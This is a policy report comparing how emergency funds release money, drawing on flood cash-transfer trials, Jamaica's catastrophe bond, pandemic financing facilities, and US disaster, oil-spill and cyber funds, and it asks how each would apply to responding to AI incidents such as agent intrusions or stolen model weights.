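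Even the early payments were sometimes late. In Nepal they started to arrive only after the water had peaked. In Nigeria, flash floods had already cut off three of the six communities from the main road when the International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, handed out the cash. The late payment in Nigeria was also delayed, by about two months according to the IRC's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*, because the floods lasted so long and staff could not reach people.

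In Nepal and Bangladesh, surveyors first visited when only the early group had been paid. Christian and colleagues used an index of how often families resort to measures such as cutting back on meals. Across the two countries, the index was 1.1 points (6.8 per cent) lower in the early group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 1.9 points. The early group's score for the variety and quality of food was 2.4 per cent higher, but the confidence interval just includes zero. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell by a tenth of a standard deviation, and life satisfaction rose by nearly a fifth. In Bangladesh, the early group had also borrowed $9 less than households still waiting.

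Once the late group was paid, the differences in food and mood disappeared. Evidence from a third group in Bangladesh, paid two months after the peak, helps to rule out the possibility that the early cash had worn off and the late cash had done nothing. About six weeks after the early households were paid, they were still eating better than households that had not yet received money. By the last survey almost all the differences had gone, though a 4 per cent gap in the coping index remained in Bangladesh.

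Christian and colleagues conclude that early payment puts households on a better path, but the results are equally consistent with a narrower reading, in which early recipients were better off for about a month while the others waited and no worse off afterwards. That benefit is worthwhile and costs the donor little if the money was going to be spent anyway, but there is no sign that it grows over time.

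In the Nigerian trial, Balana and colleagues found no significant difference in food consumption or wellbeing between households paid early and those paid late. But they surveyed households in December, a month after the late group had received its cash, so they missed the period in which the other trials found most of the benefit. The difference in food scores was 0.6 points with a standard error of 1.0, so the trial could not have ruled out an effect as large as the one in Nepal and Bangladesh. Early recipients may also have shared food with neighbours in the late group or lent them money, which is less of a problem when whole villages are randomised together.

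Early cash in Nigeria did change households' behavior. Households took about two precautions on average before the flood, and early payment raised that number by 0.17. Households paid early were also more likely to invest in farm equipment and livestock. Since everyone had received the warnings, some households evidently knew what to do but lacked the money to do it.

A trial among Mongolian herders suggests that the effect of cash paid before a severe winter depends on who receives it. Mogge, Röckert and Krähnert (2025), in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in the Context of Weather Disasters*, found no significant effect across all recipients about seven months later, but herders who had started with fewer animals ended with larger herds and invested more in them. A follow-up study, summarised in the AEA RCT Registry of economic trials, found no evidence that the payments reduced demand for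 livestock insurance. This is mildly reassuring about moral hazard, though one payment in one winter may be too little to make people expect a rescue.

### Jamaica's bond after Beryl and Melissa

Jamaica's catastrophe bond pays out when a storm meets a measured trigger, without an inspection of the damage. Hurricane Beryl passed just south of the island in July 2024 and did serious damage, but its air pressure did not meet the terms of the $150 million bond then in force, so Jamaica received nothing from it. Hurricane Melissa triggered the full payout 15 months later.

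Some of the gap after Beryl reflected the bond's intended limits rather than basis risk. Insurance Journal's *Jamaica Catastrophe Bond Headed for Full Payout After Hurricane, World Bank Says* (2025) describes the bond as cover for only the most extreme events, on top of other insurance, so it was not meant to pay out for lesser storms. That distinction would have mattered little to the people who needed help after Beryl. Two hurricanes are too few to show how often the bond would fail to pay out after an extreme one.

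Jamaica reduces the risk that a disaster will trigger no payment by holding policies that respond to different measurements. The World Bank's *Jamaica Preparedness Delivers After Devastating Hurricane* (2025) reports that a regional insurance pool, the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility, paid $70.8 million on a cyclone policy after Hurricane Melissa and $21.1 million on a separate policy for heavy rain. With the bond, the payouts totaled about $242 million. FONDEN's alternative tests for rain, flooding and wind served the same purpose, since a disaster that failed one test might meet another.

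Confirming the bond's payout took nine days, but the money was due only by 1 December, nearly five weeks after the storm, according to Business Insurance's *Jamaica to receive full $150 million cat bond payout*. WFP took three days in Bangladesh because it had used the first forecast to prepare its list of recipients and their accounts. A measured trigger can settle whether to pay, but someone still has to arrange the payment beforehand.

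### How far the findings apply to AI incidents

Some victims of an AI incident would resemble the households and towns in these studies. A small clinic, for example, would probably borrow less if it received a payment within days. The Nigerian result suggests that small organisations may need cash along with a security warning if they can't otherwise afford to act on it.

The evidence does not show whether a specialist team can stop a technical attack. Cash helped flooded families because they could still buy food with it, but forensic specialists may be unavailable at any price. The mortality results from Mexico suggest a similar limit, since FONDEN saved lives mostly where it could restore an existing service by reopening clinics.

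False alarms would also do more harm. A payment to a poor family before a flood that never comes still buys food, as Pople and colleagues point out, but a forensic team sent to a healthy data centre interrupts the centre's work and is unavailable elsewhere. Bangladesh can accept the risk of false alarms because decades of investment have made its river forecasts very accurate, and nobody has a comparable forecast for attacks by AI agents. The trials in Bangladesh and Nepal chose recipients before the flood, so they did not measure the harm from sending help to the wrong place.

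Delay may do more harm in an AI incident than it did in the trials. Families who received cash late were worse off for some weeks but then caught up. An attack that spreads through an unpatched flaw creates new victims while responders wait, so responding a day earlier could prevent damage that no later payment would undo.

A government could use ordinary cyberattacks to test whether pre-arranged response teams speed recovery. If it offered the teams to 2,000 small hospitals and utilities but could enrol only half of them in the first year, it could choose that half by lot and compare how long victims in each group took to restore service. At an assumed intrusion rate of 5 per cent a year, each group would have about 50 incidents, enough to detect a large difference in recovery time but not a small one.

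## How pandemic funds performed in real outbreaks

An outbreak is more like an attack by AI agents than a flood is, because it keeps spreading while responders look for money and specialists. Several funds are meant to pay for the first weeks of an outbreak response, and officials have drawn on most of them since 2018 for Ebola or COVID-19. The World Bank set up the most complex one, the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF), and closed it in 2021.

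### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) in 2016 because donors had been slow to fund the Ebola response in West Africa two years earlier. The Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) describes two sources of grants for the world's poorest countries. A cash window held donors' money, which a steering body could award when a government asked for help. An insurance window offered much larger sums, but only if an outbreak met measurable conditions.

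The Bank arranged up to $425 million of insurance in July 2017. Catastrophe bonds, like those Jamaica uses for hurricanes, supplied $320 million. The other $105 million came from swaps, contracts in which insurance companies collected a premium and agreed to pay if an outbreak met the terms. Donors paid the premiums for the countries covered.

No single disease could release the full $425 million. Class A of the cover, worth $275 million, was for influenza and coronaviruses, but a coronavirus could claim only 16.67 per cent of it. Class B, worth $150 million, was for coronaviruses, Ebola and its relatives, and several other diseases such as Lassa fever. The most that a coronavirus could release was therefore

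0.1667 × $275 million + $150 million ≈ $195.8 million

The Bank chose the triggers with the World Health Organization (WHO), using records of past outbreaks. For COVID-19, all of these conditions had to hold:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 people had died in countries served by the Bank's main lending arms.
- At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
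- Confirmed cases made up more than 20 per cent of the total.
- Cases in the Bank's client countries were growing exponentially, according to an independent calculation agent.

### Why Ebola in the Congo released no insurance money

By July 2019, an Ebola outbreak that had begun the year before in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) had killed 1,700 people. The insurance could pay $45 million after 250 confirmed deaths, but only if at least 20 people had also died in a second country (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *The devil's in the detail*). The virus had crossed into Uganda, where three people died in June (Health Policy Watch, *Ebola outbreak in DRC declared a public health emergency of international concern*), too few for the insurance to pay anything.

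The cash window did pay, giving $50 million for this outbreak in 2019. In February the steering body approved up to $20 million within three days of the DRC's request, according to a World Bank release on ReliefWeb, a UN information service. Half went out at once, and the World Bank's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility approves up to US$ 20 million contribution* (2019) records that members planned to decide on the rest a month later. The year's total was slightly more than the insurance would have paid at 250 deaths, and the steering body could approve it without waiting for 20 deaths in a second country.

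Some of the insurance gap was intentional, as it was when Hurricane Beryl did not meet the terms of Jamaica's bond. The Bank had bought cover for outbreaks that crossed borders. But the second-country rule had a perverse effect, because the low number of deaths in Uganda, which the country's precautions probably helped to achieve, also kept the insurance from paying. A fund for AI incidents would have the same flaw if it paid only after an attack had reached a set number of organisations, since early containment would disqualify the victims.

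### Four months to a COVID-19 payout

China notified WHO of the COVID-19 outbreak on 31 December 2019, so the 12-week condition was met on 24 March 2020. The growth condition took longer because the calculation agent, AIR Worldwide, needed two weeks of data, for which it used 31 March to 13 April. According to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* page, the finding that COVID-19 met the payout conditions came on 16 April, 107 days after China's notice. On 27 April the steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, allocating $1 million to $15 million to each.

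The insurers and investors then had to pay. The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020) reports that $63.3 million arrived in April and that the remaining $132.5 million, from bondholders, was due on 15 May. The Bank finished transferring the money for use in the 64 countries by 30 September. Distribution therefore took up to 167 days after the trigger, longer than the 107 days it had taken to meet the conditions, so a faster trigger would have shortened only part of the delay.

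### The critics' case and the Bank's reply

Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the Bank, called the PEF "an embarrassing mistake". Olga Jonas, another former Bank economist, objected that it paid out only after people had died. Tacheva and colleagues collect these criticisms and also cite Ritchie and Plant's calculation of the cost of delay. WHO estimated that an effective response to Ebola in West Africa would have cost $5 million in the first month of the 2014 outbreak. The estimate rose to $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. A $45 million payout would have been nine times the cost in the first month but less than a tenth of the cost four months later.

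Zhu, another critic they cite, argues that poor countries should have received money before their first case, when border checks and extra hospital capacity would have done the most good. The PEF's rules excluded neighbouring countries that the outbreak had not yet reached. This objection is stronger for AI attacks, because organisations that share a flaw with the first victim need patches before the attackers arrive.

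The insurance was also expensive. Global Health Advocates, a campaign group, put premiums and fees at $39 million a year, against expected payouts of $20 million. Paying roughly twice the expected payout is not unusual for catastrophe cover, though, and Jamaica's bond costs about 2.7 times its expected payout. The group also argues that the Bank had to make payouts unlikely in order to attract investors. But investors will accept a likelier payout for a higher premium, so the donors' budget probably constrained the design as well. An earlier trigger would have fired for more outbreaks that later died out, and donors would have had to pay for those too.

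The Bank replies that donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and poor countries received $195.84 million. Meenan also notes in *The future of pandemic financing* that the payout exceeded the public money invested, and argues that the ambition to plan for pandemic risk was sound. But one payout can't show that the insurance was good value, any more than one house fire can show that a homeowner paid a fair premium. If the $107.2 million had been in the cash window instead, the steering body could have spent it on Ebola in 2018 or on COVID-19 in January 2020, though it would have had $88.6 million less to give in total.

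The Bank also defends the timing. It says the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62 per cent of the world total, when the conditions were met. By 24 April, three days before the steering body allocated the money, they had more than seven times as many (35,195, according to Artemis). The payout still came early in the pandemic for many of these countries.

The Bank committed up to $160 billion to fighting COVID-19 in addition to the PEF money, and some of that moved sooner than the PEF payout. *Consider inequality*, an article written before the insurance paid, reports that the Bank had just approved a $1.9 billion fast-track package, nearly ten times the eventual payout. It also reports that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the insurance criteria. The Bank could already lend on that scale at its own discretion, so the bonds added little money and did not make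 funding arrive sooner.

The Bank did not renew the insurance when the bonds matured in July 2020. *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, an opinion article in Devex, argued that the middle of a pandemic was the wrong time to shelve the scheme. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* points out that there are no established standards for such triggers, so anyone designing a replacement would have little to follow.

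### WHO's small, quick fund

WHO officials decide when to use the agency's Contingency Fund for Emergencies, without waiting for a measured threshold to be met. They can send small sums within about a day, which suits the start of an outbreak, when a team needs vehicles, fuel and test kits before anyone has a reliable count of deaths.

In 2026 Bundibugyo, a strain of Ebola with no approved vaccine, broke out in the DRC. WHO received an alert about an unknown illness on 5 May, and a laboratory identified the virus on 15 May, according to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). Freedom Online's *WHO releases emergency funds as Ebola response scales in DRC, Uganda* (2026) reports that WHO had released $3.9 million from the fund by 25 May. That amount would last about five days at the rate budgeted for the response to the DRC's previous large outbreak, which was $148 million for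 the six months from February 2019.

Larger funds therefore have to take over quickly. The UN released about $60 million from a separate emergency fund on 22 May, according to The Citizen's *UN sends emergency funds and staff to tackle Congo Ebola crisis* (2026). WHO also has to ask donors to replace what it spends. This is awkward for a fund meant to stop outbreaks while they are small, because when it succeeds, donors see no disaster to respond to.

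### Two American funds, one of them nearly empty

In 2018 the US Congress created the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026), the money can be used if the health secretary either declares a public health emergency or determines that an infectious disease emergency may be imminent and could affect national security or Americans' health.

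The secretary used the second route on January 25, 2020, to release $105 million for COVID-19. The Congressional Research Service's *Another Coronavirus Emerges* notes that he had not yet declared an emergency. The release came 25 days after China's notice to WHO and 82 days before COVID-19 met the PEF's conditions. The money was for airport screening, quarantine facilities, diagnostic tests and treatment supplies, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2020). A similar power would help after a theft of model weights, when the danger may be clear before anyone is harmed.

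The reserve gave only a short head start. Eight days later, the health department reportedly told Congress it intended to move up to $136 million from other accounts, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). Congress then added $600 million to the reserve through two emergency laws, more than two-thirds of the $875 million it has appropriated for the reserve since 2019. Regular appropriations since the pandemic began have ranged from $10 million to $35 million a year. The reserve still held $541.3 million in March 2026, largely because of the emergency money Congress added during the pandemic.

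A 2023 review by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the CDC had used $211 million of the $800 million the fund had received by then. Health officials told GAO that having money ready and regularly replenished had helped the CDC act before threats worsened. They benefit from the fund, so their praise is weak evidence. They also complained that the fund covers only infectious diseases, a limit that would rule out using it to respond to an AI attack on hospitals.

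The much older Public Health Emergency Fund is not limited to infectious disease, but it has almost no money. GAO found that the health department had not used it for more than 25 years, and its balance in 2026 was $56,508. At the $500 an hour assumed earlier, that would pay forty AI incident specialists for less than three hours. Congress gave the department legal power to spend from the fund but stopped putting money into it. That mistake would be easy to repeat with a fund for a threat that has not yet caused a disaster.

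Before the CDC had its reserve, it depended on Congress to act in time. The United States gave $21 million in the first six months of the West African Ebola outbreak, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Congress provided $1.771 billion for the CDC's Ebola work in December 2014, when the outbreak was already large. On 18 June 2026, the CDC made $107 million available for Ebola response, 34 days after the laboratory identified the virus, according to The Straits Times' *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response* (2026). The money came from the reserve fund, according to Serrari Group, a financial information site. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) found that American response money had moved at least as fast as in earlier Ebola outbreaks.

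### Newer funds and the 2026 Ebola outbreak

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank administers, normally pays for preparedness, such as disease surveillance and laboratories. Its staff were developing an emergency mechanism by October 2024, according to the Pandemic Fund's *Minutes 14th Board Meeting* (2025). The board first activated its emergency procedures for Bundibugyo on 29 May 2026, 12 days after WHO declared an international emergency, and approved up to $220.6 million.

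Most of that money was to be redirected from existing grants. The Pandemic Fund's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026) explains that up to $175.7 million would come from projects already under way in nine countries, including the DRC. The other $44.9 million would come from faster approval of projects in Uganda, the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo. Redirecting a grant is quick because the contracts and bank accounts already exist. But a country can redirect only what it has not yet spent, and it gives up some preparation for the next outbreak. Countries also had to request the financing, so the board's figure was a maximum.

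Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, committed up to $50 million from its First Response Fund on the same day. That is the most its chief executive can approve without going to the board. According to Gavi (2026), $10 million was for immediate release to support countries' response plans. The other $40 million was to help manufacturers commit to producing a vaccine, through a financial arrangement that Gavi was still designing.

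Donors' payments lagged well behind their pledges. On 18 June the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) said that donors had pledged $910 million but released less than $90 million for the affected countries. By late October, pledges had reached about $3 billion, of which donors had paid 35 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC calls for urgent Ebola funding as cases spread* (2026).

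Confirmed cases rose from 875 to 9,735 between those two reports. The money released came to about $100,000 per case on the first date and about $108,000 on the second. Donor funding therefore grew roughly in proportion to the outbreak, although early finance is meant to arrive before an outbreak grows.

The COVID-19 delays in the table run from China's notice on 31 December 2019, and the Bundibugyo delays run from WHO's first alert on 5 May 2026, unless the entry gives another starting point.

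| Facility | Size | Trigger | Decision-maker | Delay | Refill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEF insurance | $425 million in all; $195.84 million for a coronavirus | Measured deaths, spread, growth and elapsed time | Calculation agent; steering body divided the money | COVID-19: 107 days to trigger, 136 to bondholders' due date | New premiums and investors; the Bank did not renew |
| PEF cash window | $61.4 million paid in 2018 and 2019 | Government request | Steering body, on which Australia, Germany and Japan voted | 3 days from request to approval in February 2019 | Donor grants |
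| WHO Contingency Fund | $3.9 million released for Bundibugyo by 25 May 2026 | Discretion | WHO officials | Bundibugyo: 20 days at most | Donations |
| CDC reserve fund | $541.3 million in March 2026 | Declared emergency, or a finding that one may be imminent | US health secretary | COVID-19: 25 days to release; Bundibugyo: 44 days | Yearly and emergency appropriations |
| US Public Health Emergency Fund | $56,508 | Public health emergency | US health secretary | Unused for over 25 years | Congress has added nothing for many years |
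| Pandemic Fund emergency procedures | Up to $220.6 million for Bundibugyo | Board vote | Governing board | Bundibugyo: 24 days to approval | Mostly redirected from existing grants |
| Gavi First Response Fund | Up to $50 million without a board vote | Discretion | Chief executive | Bundibugyo: 24 days to commitment | Gavi's donors |

These delays are only roughly comparable because they end at different stages. A board approves money before it is transferred, and a nurse or laboratory can use it only after the transfer. But the discretionary funds took only weeks, while the insurance took more than three months. The PEF's cash window shows that a committee can also decide quickly if it has few voting members and money already in the account.

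### No rerun without the fund

When the Bank launched its bonds in 2017, one of its officials said the bonds could have raised $100 million early in the 2014 Ebola outbreak, according to the news digest *NEWS*. Nobody can test that claim or say how many infections the money would have prevented. Economists studying Mexico's FONDEN could compare many towns just above and just below a rainfall threshold, but the PEF's insurance paid for one of the three outbreaks monitored under it, which leaves no similar group for comparison.

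Comparing outbreaks can mislead. Several funds acted within weeks in the 2026 Ebola outbreak, yet by week 23 Africa CDC counted 3.2 times as many cases as in the West African outbreak, apparently at the same stage. Fast money did not cause that difference. There was no vaccine to buy, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) identifies growing insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. It reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the DRC by 17 November. Without the early payments, the outbreak might have been worse or much the same.

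Delays are easier to measure than deaths prevented. A government with an AI emergency fund could record when it received the first alert, when an official approved the money, when the money arrived and when specialists began work. After a few dozen incidents, reviewers could tell whether most of the delay came from the fund's trigger, the payment system or finding specialists.

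## How US disaster, oil-spill and cyber funds release money

Three US federal funds cover disasters, oil spills and cyber incidents, and a designated official decides when to release money from each. The President opens the Disaster Relief Fund, which pays for most of the government's immediate response to hurricanes, fires and floods. A federal officer at the scene of a spill can draw on the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. The Secretary of Homeland Security can open the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which is the closest thing the country has to an emergency fund for AI incidents, though officials appear never to have spent any of it.

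### The President's declaration

Under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster law, a governor who believes a disaster is more than the state can handle asks the President for a declaration. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assesses the damage and advises the President, who is not bound by any formula. KGTV's *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026) reports an Associated Press finding that President Trump was taking longer to approve aid, and that denials fell disproportionately on Democratic-led states. Republican-led Texas was also refused aid, and Foxhall (2026), in *FEMA won't help Texans after July 2026 floods*, reported in October that Governor Greg Abbott was considering an appeal. According to Brown (2026), in *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*, states struggle to judge how much of their own money to set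 aside because they don't know what federal support they can count on.

Under the Stafford Act, the President can declare a major disaster or an emergency, and an AI incident would usually qualify only for an emergency declaration, the weaker of the two. A major disaster is a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause, so an attack that shut down hospital computers would not qualify. The President could instead declare an emergency, which covers almost any occasion when states need federal help to save lives or protect property. But aid for a single emergency is limited to $5 million unless the President finds that more is needed and reports this to Congress.

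The two declarations also draw on different money. The Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Relief Fund State of Play* (2026) explains that the fund has had two parts since 2012. The part for major disasters has made up more than 98 per cent of the fund's commitments since fiscal 2020. Emergencies draw on a much smaller "base", which also pays for firefighting grants and for moving staff and supplies into place before a storm. Congress gave the fund $12.558 billion in fiscal 2019, of which $558 million was for the base.

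### A budget that leaves out the worst disasters

Congress adds money to the Disaster Relief Fund every year, and the money does not expire. In its yearly request, FEMA leaves out any new disaster that would cost the fund more than $500 million, and warns that Congress will have to appropriate more if one happens. The Congressional Research Service's *The Disaster Relief Fund* traces this practice back to at least the 1980s, when such disasters were rarer. As a result, the yearly appropriation covers ordinary years, and most of the fund's money has come from supplemental appropriations.

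FEMA has also struggled to predict the cost of an emergency that affects every state at once. By March 2024 it had committed $125.3 billion to COVID-19, the first nationwide public health emergency the fund had covered. GAO's *Disaster Relief Fund* (2024) found that FEMA had missed its own target of estimating costs to within 10 per cent of actual commitments in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2023. GAO recommended that FEMA document what it had learned. FEMA disagreed, and as of January 2026 GAO rated the recommendation as only partially addressed.

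When its disaster fund runs low, FEMA moves to "immediate needs funding". It keeps paying for lifesaving work and direct aid to survivors but postpones new commitments to rebuilding and prevention. In 2024 these restrictions lasted 55 days and delayed about $9.5 billion of commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service. NOTUS, a news site, counts 11 such periods since 2001, including one in April 2026.

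That one came during a 75-day partial shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, after Congress failed to agree on its budget. The fund had about $9.3 billion for major disasters at the end of January. News4JAX's *FEMA funding restored after shutdown ends as wildfires burn in Georgia* (2026) says it fell to about $3 billion, while *As Disaster Relief Fund Runs Dry, Murray Again Calls on House Republicans*, from Senator Patty Murray's office, puts the balance at $1.6 billion on 29 April, the day FEMA imposed the restrictions. The Senate had passed a bill with $26.4 billion for the fund on 27 March. *Congress OKs FEMA funding bill after record lapse* (Picon, 2026) reports that the House approved it on 30 April. FEMA could keep responding in the meantime because it still had money from earlier appropriations, which is a good argument for letting any emergency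 fund carry money over.

Payment can be slow even when a disaster has been declared and the fund has enough money. E&E News' *FEMA allots $5B in disaster aid* reports that spending reviews by Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, slowed reimbursements until senators and governors appealed to the administration in person.

### Oil spills and the officer on the scene

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund avoids several of these delays. Congress created it in 1986 but did not authorise spending from it until the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude in Alaska. Its main income has been a tax of 9 cents on each barrel of oil that refineries receive or companies import. At 16 million barrels a day, roughly what US refineries process, the tax would raise about $525 million a year. Congress has let the tax lapse more than once,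 and its 2020 extension ran only to the end of 2025.

Each year $50 million from the fund becomes available for emergencies without a new vote in Congress. If that is too little, the Coast Guard can take an advance of up to $100 million from the rest of the fund. Even that was not enough for the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, so Congress passed a law that June allowing repeated advances for it.

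The federal on-scene coordinator, usually a Coast Guard officer on the coast and an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) official inland, draws on the money. The coordinator asks the Coast Guard office that manages the fund for an account number and a spending ceiling, and can then hire clean-up contractors immediately, without a disaster declaration. The coordinator can act on a substantial threat of a spill, such as a tanker aground with its hull intact, and doesn't need to know whose oil it is. A similar rule would have helped in July 2026, when Hugging Face knew for days that agents had broken in but didn't know who was operating them.

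The government then bills the polluter. The owner or operator of the ship or facility is liable for clean-up costs and damages up to a legal limit. The limit does not apply if the cause was gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules. Fishermen and other victims normally claim from the polluter first, and can claim from the fund if they have no settlement after 90 days. If investigators never find the polluter, or it cannot pay, the fund covers the loss, so the oil industry as a whole has paid for much of it through the tax.

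An industry levy could also pay for an AI fund, and an officer with a spending ceiling could hire forensic specialists as easily as oil-skimming boats. Proving who is responsible would be harder with AI. Investigators can often match spilled oil to a ship's tanks by its chemistry, but an attacker running a downloaded model may leave no evidence that identifies them.

### What the cyber fund's statute allows

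Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman introduced the *Cyber Response and Recovery Act* in April 2021, and Congress enacted a version of it that November as part of an infrastructure law. The provisions are now in sections 677a to 677g of title 6 of the U.S. Code.

Only the Secretary of Homeland Security can open the fund, after consulting the National Cyber Director, a White House official. The Secretary cannot delegate the decision and must find both that a specific "significant incident" has happened or is likely to happen imminently, and that the resources available without the fund are probably insufficient for an effective response.

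A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the Secretary can renew it. The Secretary must notify Congress immediately, explaining why other resources are not enough and naming the perpetrator if known. A notice must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, within 72 hours, without naming any affected person or company. A report on the money and its effects is due within 180 days.

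Federal, state, local and tribal bodies can receive help from the fund, as can private companies. CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, can use the fund to analyse malware, search networks for intruders and fix weaknesses. It can also make grants for replacement hardware and software or for contract staff. The government may provide some of this help free and ask for repayment of the rest.

However, the fund can receive repayments only from federal agencies. If an AI developer's agents damaged a hundred companies, the government would have no way under the statute to bill the developer and put the money back into the fund, so any replacement money would have to come from taxpayers.

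### Whether an AI incident would qualify

The statute does not mention AI, so whether it covers an AI incident depends on how its general terms apply. It takes its definition of "incident" from another federal law. That definition covers an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, as well as a violation, or imminent threat of violation, of law, security policies or acceptable-use policies.

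| Test in the statute | Weight leak | Control incident |
|---|---|---|
| It is an "incident" | Theft qualifies, because weights are information. A developer's deliberate decision to publish its weights does not | A break-in by an agent qualifies. A foolish payment by an agent with permission to make payments may not |
| It causes, or will probably cause, demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety | Probably met for a leading model, though officials would have to rely on a forecast | Depends on scale. Hospital outages would qualify, and a model spending test cryptocurrency would not |
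| It is outside national security systems and certain defence and intelligence systems | Met for a commercial data centre, but perhaps not for a copy that a contractor runs for the Pentagon | The same |
| It is specific, and has happened or is imminent | Met while a transfer is running. General worry about a laboratory's security is not enough | A near-miss qualifies only if the danger is still present |
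| Other resources are probably insufficient | Hard to show if the developer is rich and cooperative | Easier if the victims are clinics and small towns |

Most serious cases would pass the first four tests. The last is less certain because the statute does not specify whose "otherwise available resources" count. A Secretary could include the money and engineers of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars and conclude that public money is unnecessary. That would be reasonable for securing the company's own data centre, but a poor reason to refuse help to organisations that might be attacked using a stolen model.

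The permitted uses fit hospital break-ins by agents better than they fit weight leaks. Repairing the hospitals is close to what Congress had in mind. After a weight leak, responders would first want to test what the stolen model can do, and the fund could cover that work only if CISA classified it as "analytic support". Law enforcement would be responsible for seizing the thief's servers. CISA can coordinate with law enforcement, but the fund is not designed to finance its work. The permitted uses also do not include compensation for lost income.

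After a theft, the public notice could also let readers guess the victim's name, because so few companies build leading models. If a foreign intelligence service was responsible, it would learn from the notice that the theft had been discovered. Congress allowed a classified annex to the notification it receives, but made no such exception for the notice in the Federal Register.

### Nearly $100 million, apparently untouched

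The infrastructure law gave the fund $20 million for each fiscal year from 2022 to 2026. The department's inspector general gets $50,000 of that each year, leaving $19.95 million. The White House budget office must approve the release of such money to agencies, and the website OpenOMB publishes the approvals.

OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025) shows that the government carried the whole of the 2022, 2023 and 2024 instalments into fiscal 2026, which began on 1 October 2025. It also shows that the budget office made the 2025 and 2026 instalments available in full. The fund therefore had at least $79.8 million for fiscal 2026, and $99.75 million if nobody had spent any of the 2025 instalment.

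These balances cover a period with some very serious cyberattacks. In February 2024 criminals disabled Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments, leaving pharmacies and hospitals across the country unable to bill insurers. The fund held three instalments at the time, and all three still had their full balances 19 months later. The government instead helped hospitals and doctors with billions of dollars in advance Medicare payments.

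### The water attacks of summer 2026

A more recent test came on 26 and 27 July 2026, when intruders reached the equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to WaterTechOnline's *Minnesota Water Systems Hit by Coordinated Cyberattack*. By late August, the number of affected states had reached nine, Teale (2026) reports in *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks*. The attacks are not known to have involved AI, but a campaign by AI agents might look similar, with many small victims and one shared weakness.

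Many utilities run pumps and valves with small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers, and some had connected these to the internet with weak passwords or none. The attackers disconnected controllers and changed passwords to lock operators out, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). The FBI and the EPA said tampering had caused flooding and loss of water pressure. An analyst at the water industry's information-sharing centre said such attacks had led to notices telling people to boil their water.

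State officials told MPR News that the cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems had caused no contamination or loss of service, though parts of some systems went offline (*Walz criticizes Trump's response to Minnesota cyberattacks*, 2026). *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that the attackers shut down one town's treatment plant, but the town still had running water from its water tower.

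There is no public sign that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin declared a significant incident. A declaration would have required a public notice within three days, and press coverage of the attacks and the aid that followed mentions none. Federal help in the first week consisted mainly of warnings and investigation. CISA told utilities to take their controllers off the internet, according to Stanciuc (2026), *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack*. Minnesota's technology agency started its own incident response and worked with federal and local partners. Governor Tim Walz overstated the case when he accused Trump of refusing to help the states, since federal agencies were involved, but there is no record of emergency federal money for the towns.

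Longer-term help took more time. On 3 August, New York responded to the attacks elsewhere by awarding more than $9 million to 153 local projects, an average of about $59,000 each (Heyward, 2026, *New York awards $9M to protect water systems after cyberattacks*). At the end of the month, the Trump administration began a six-month trial of cyber and AI tools for Texas water systems (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*). A new Water Watch Center also opened in August. By late November, more than 100 systems had contacted it, and utilities in 26 states had signed up for help (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*).

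### Why nobody opened the fund

One reason may be that other budgets were enough. Operators could run pumps by hand, reset passwords and reprogram controllers without a large federal grant, and Minnesota already had an incident-response team. The state had also moved quickly in the spring, when Walz sent the National Guard the day after an attack disrupted Winona County's services on 6 April (The National Law Review, *Winona County Victim of Cyber Attack*, 2026). A Secretary could have concluded in good faith that Minnesota did not need the fund to get through the first week.

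That is less convincing for the months that followed. Workers at the affected systems told MPR News they were trying to improve security on tight budgets, and the statute allows grants for equipment to "harden" systems as part of recovery. An October commentary in CyberScoop, *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, still called for federal support and hands-on help for smaller utilities.

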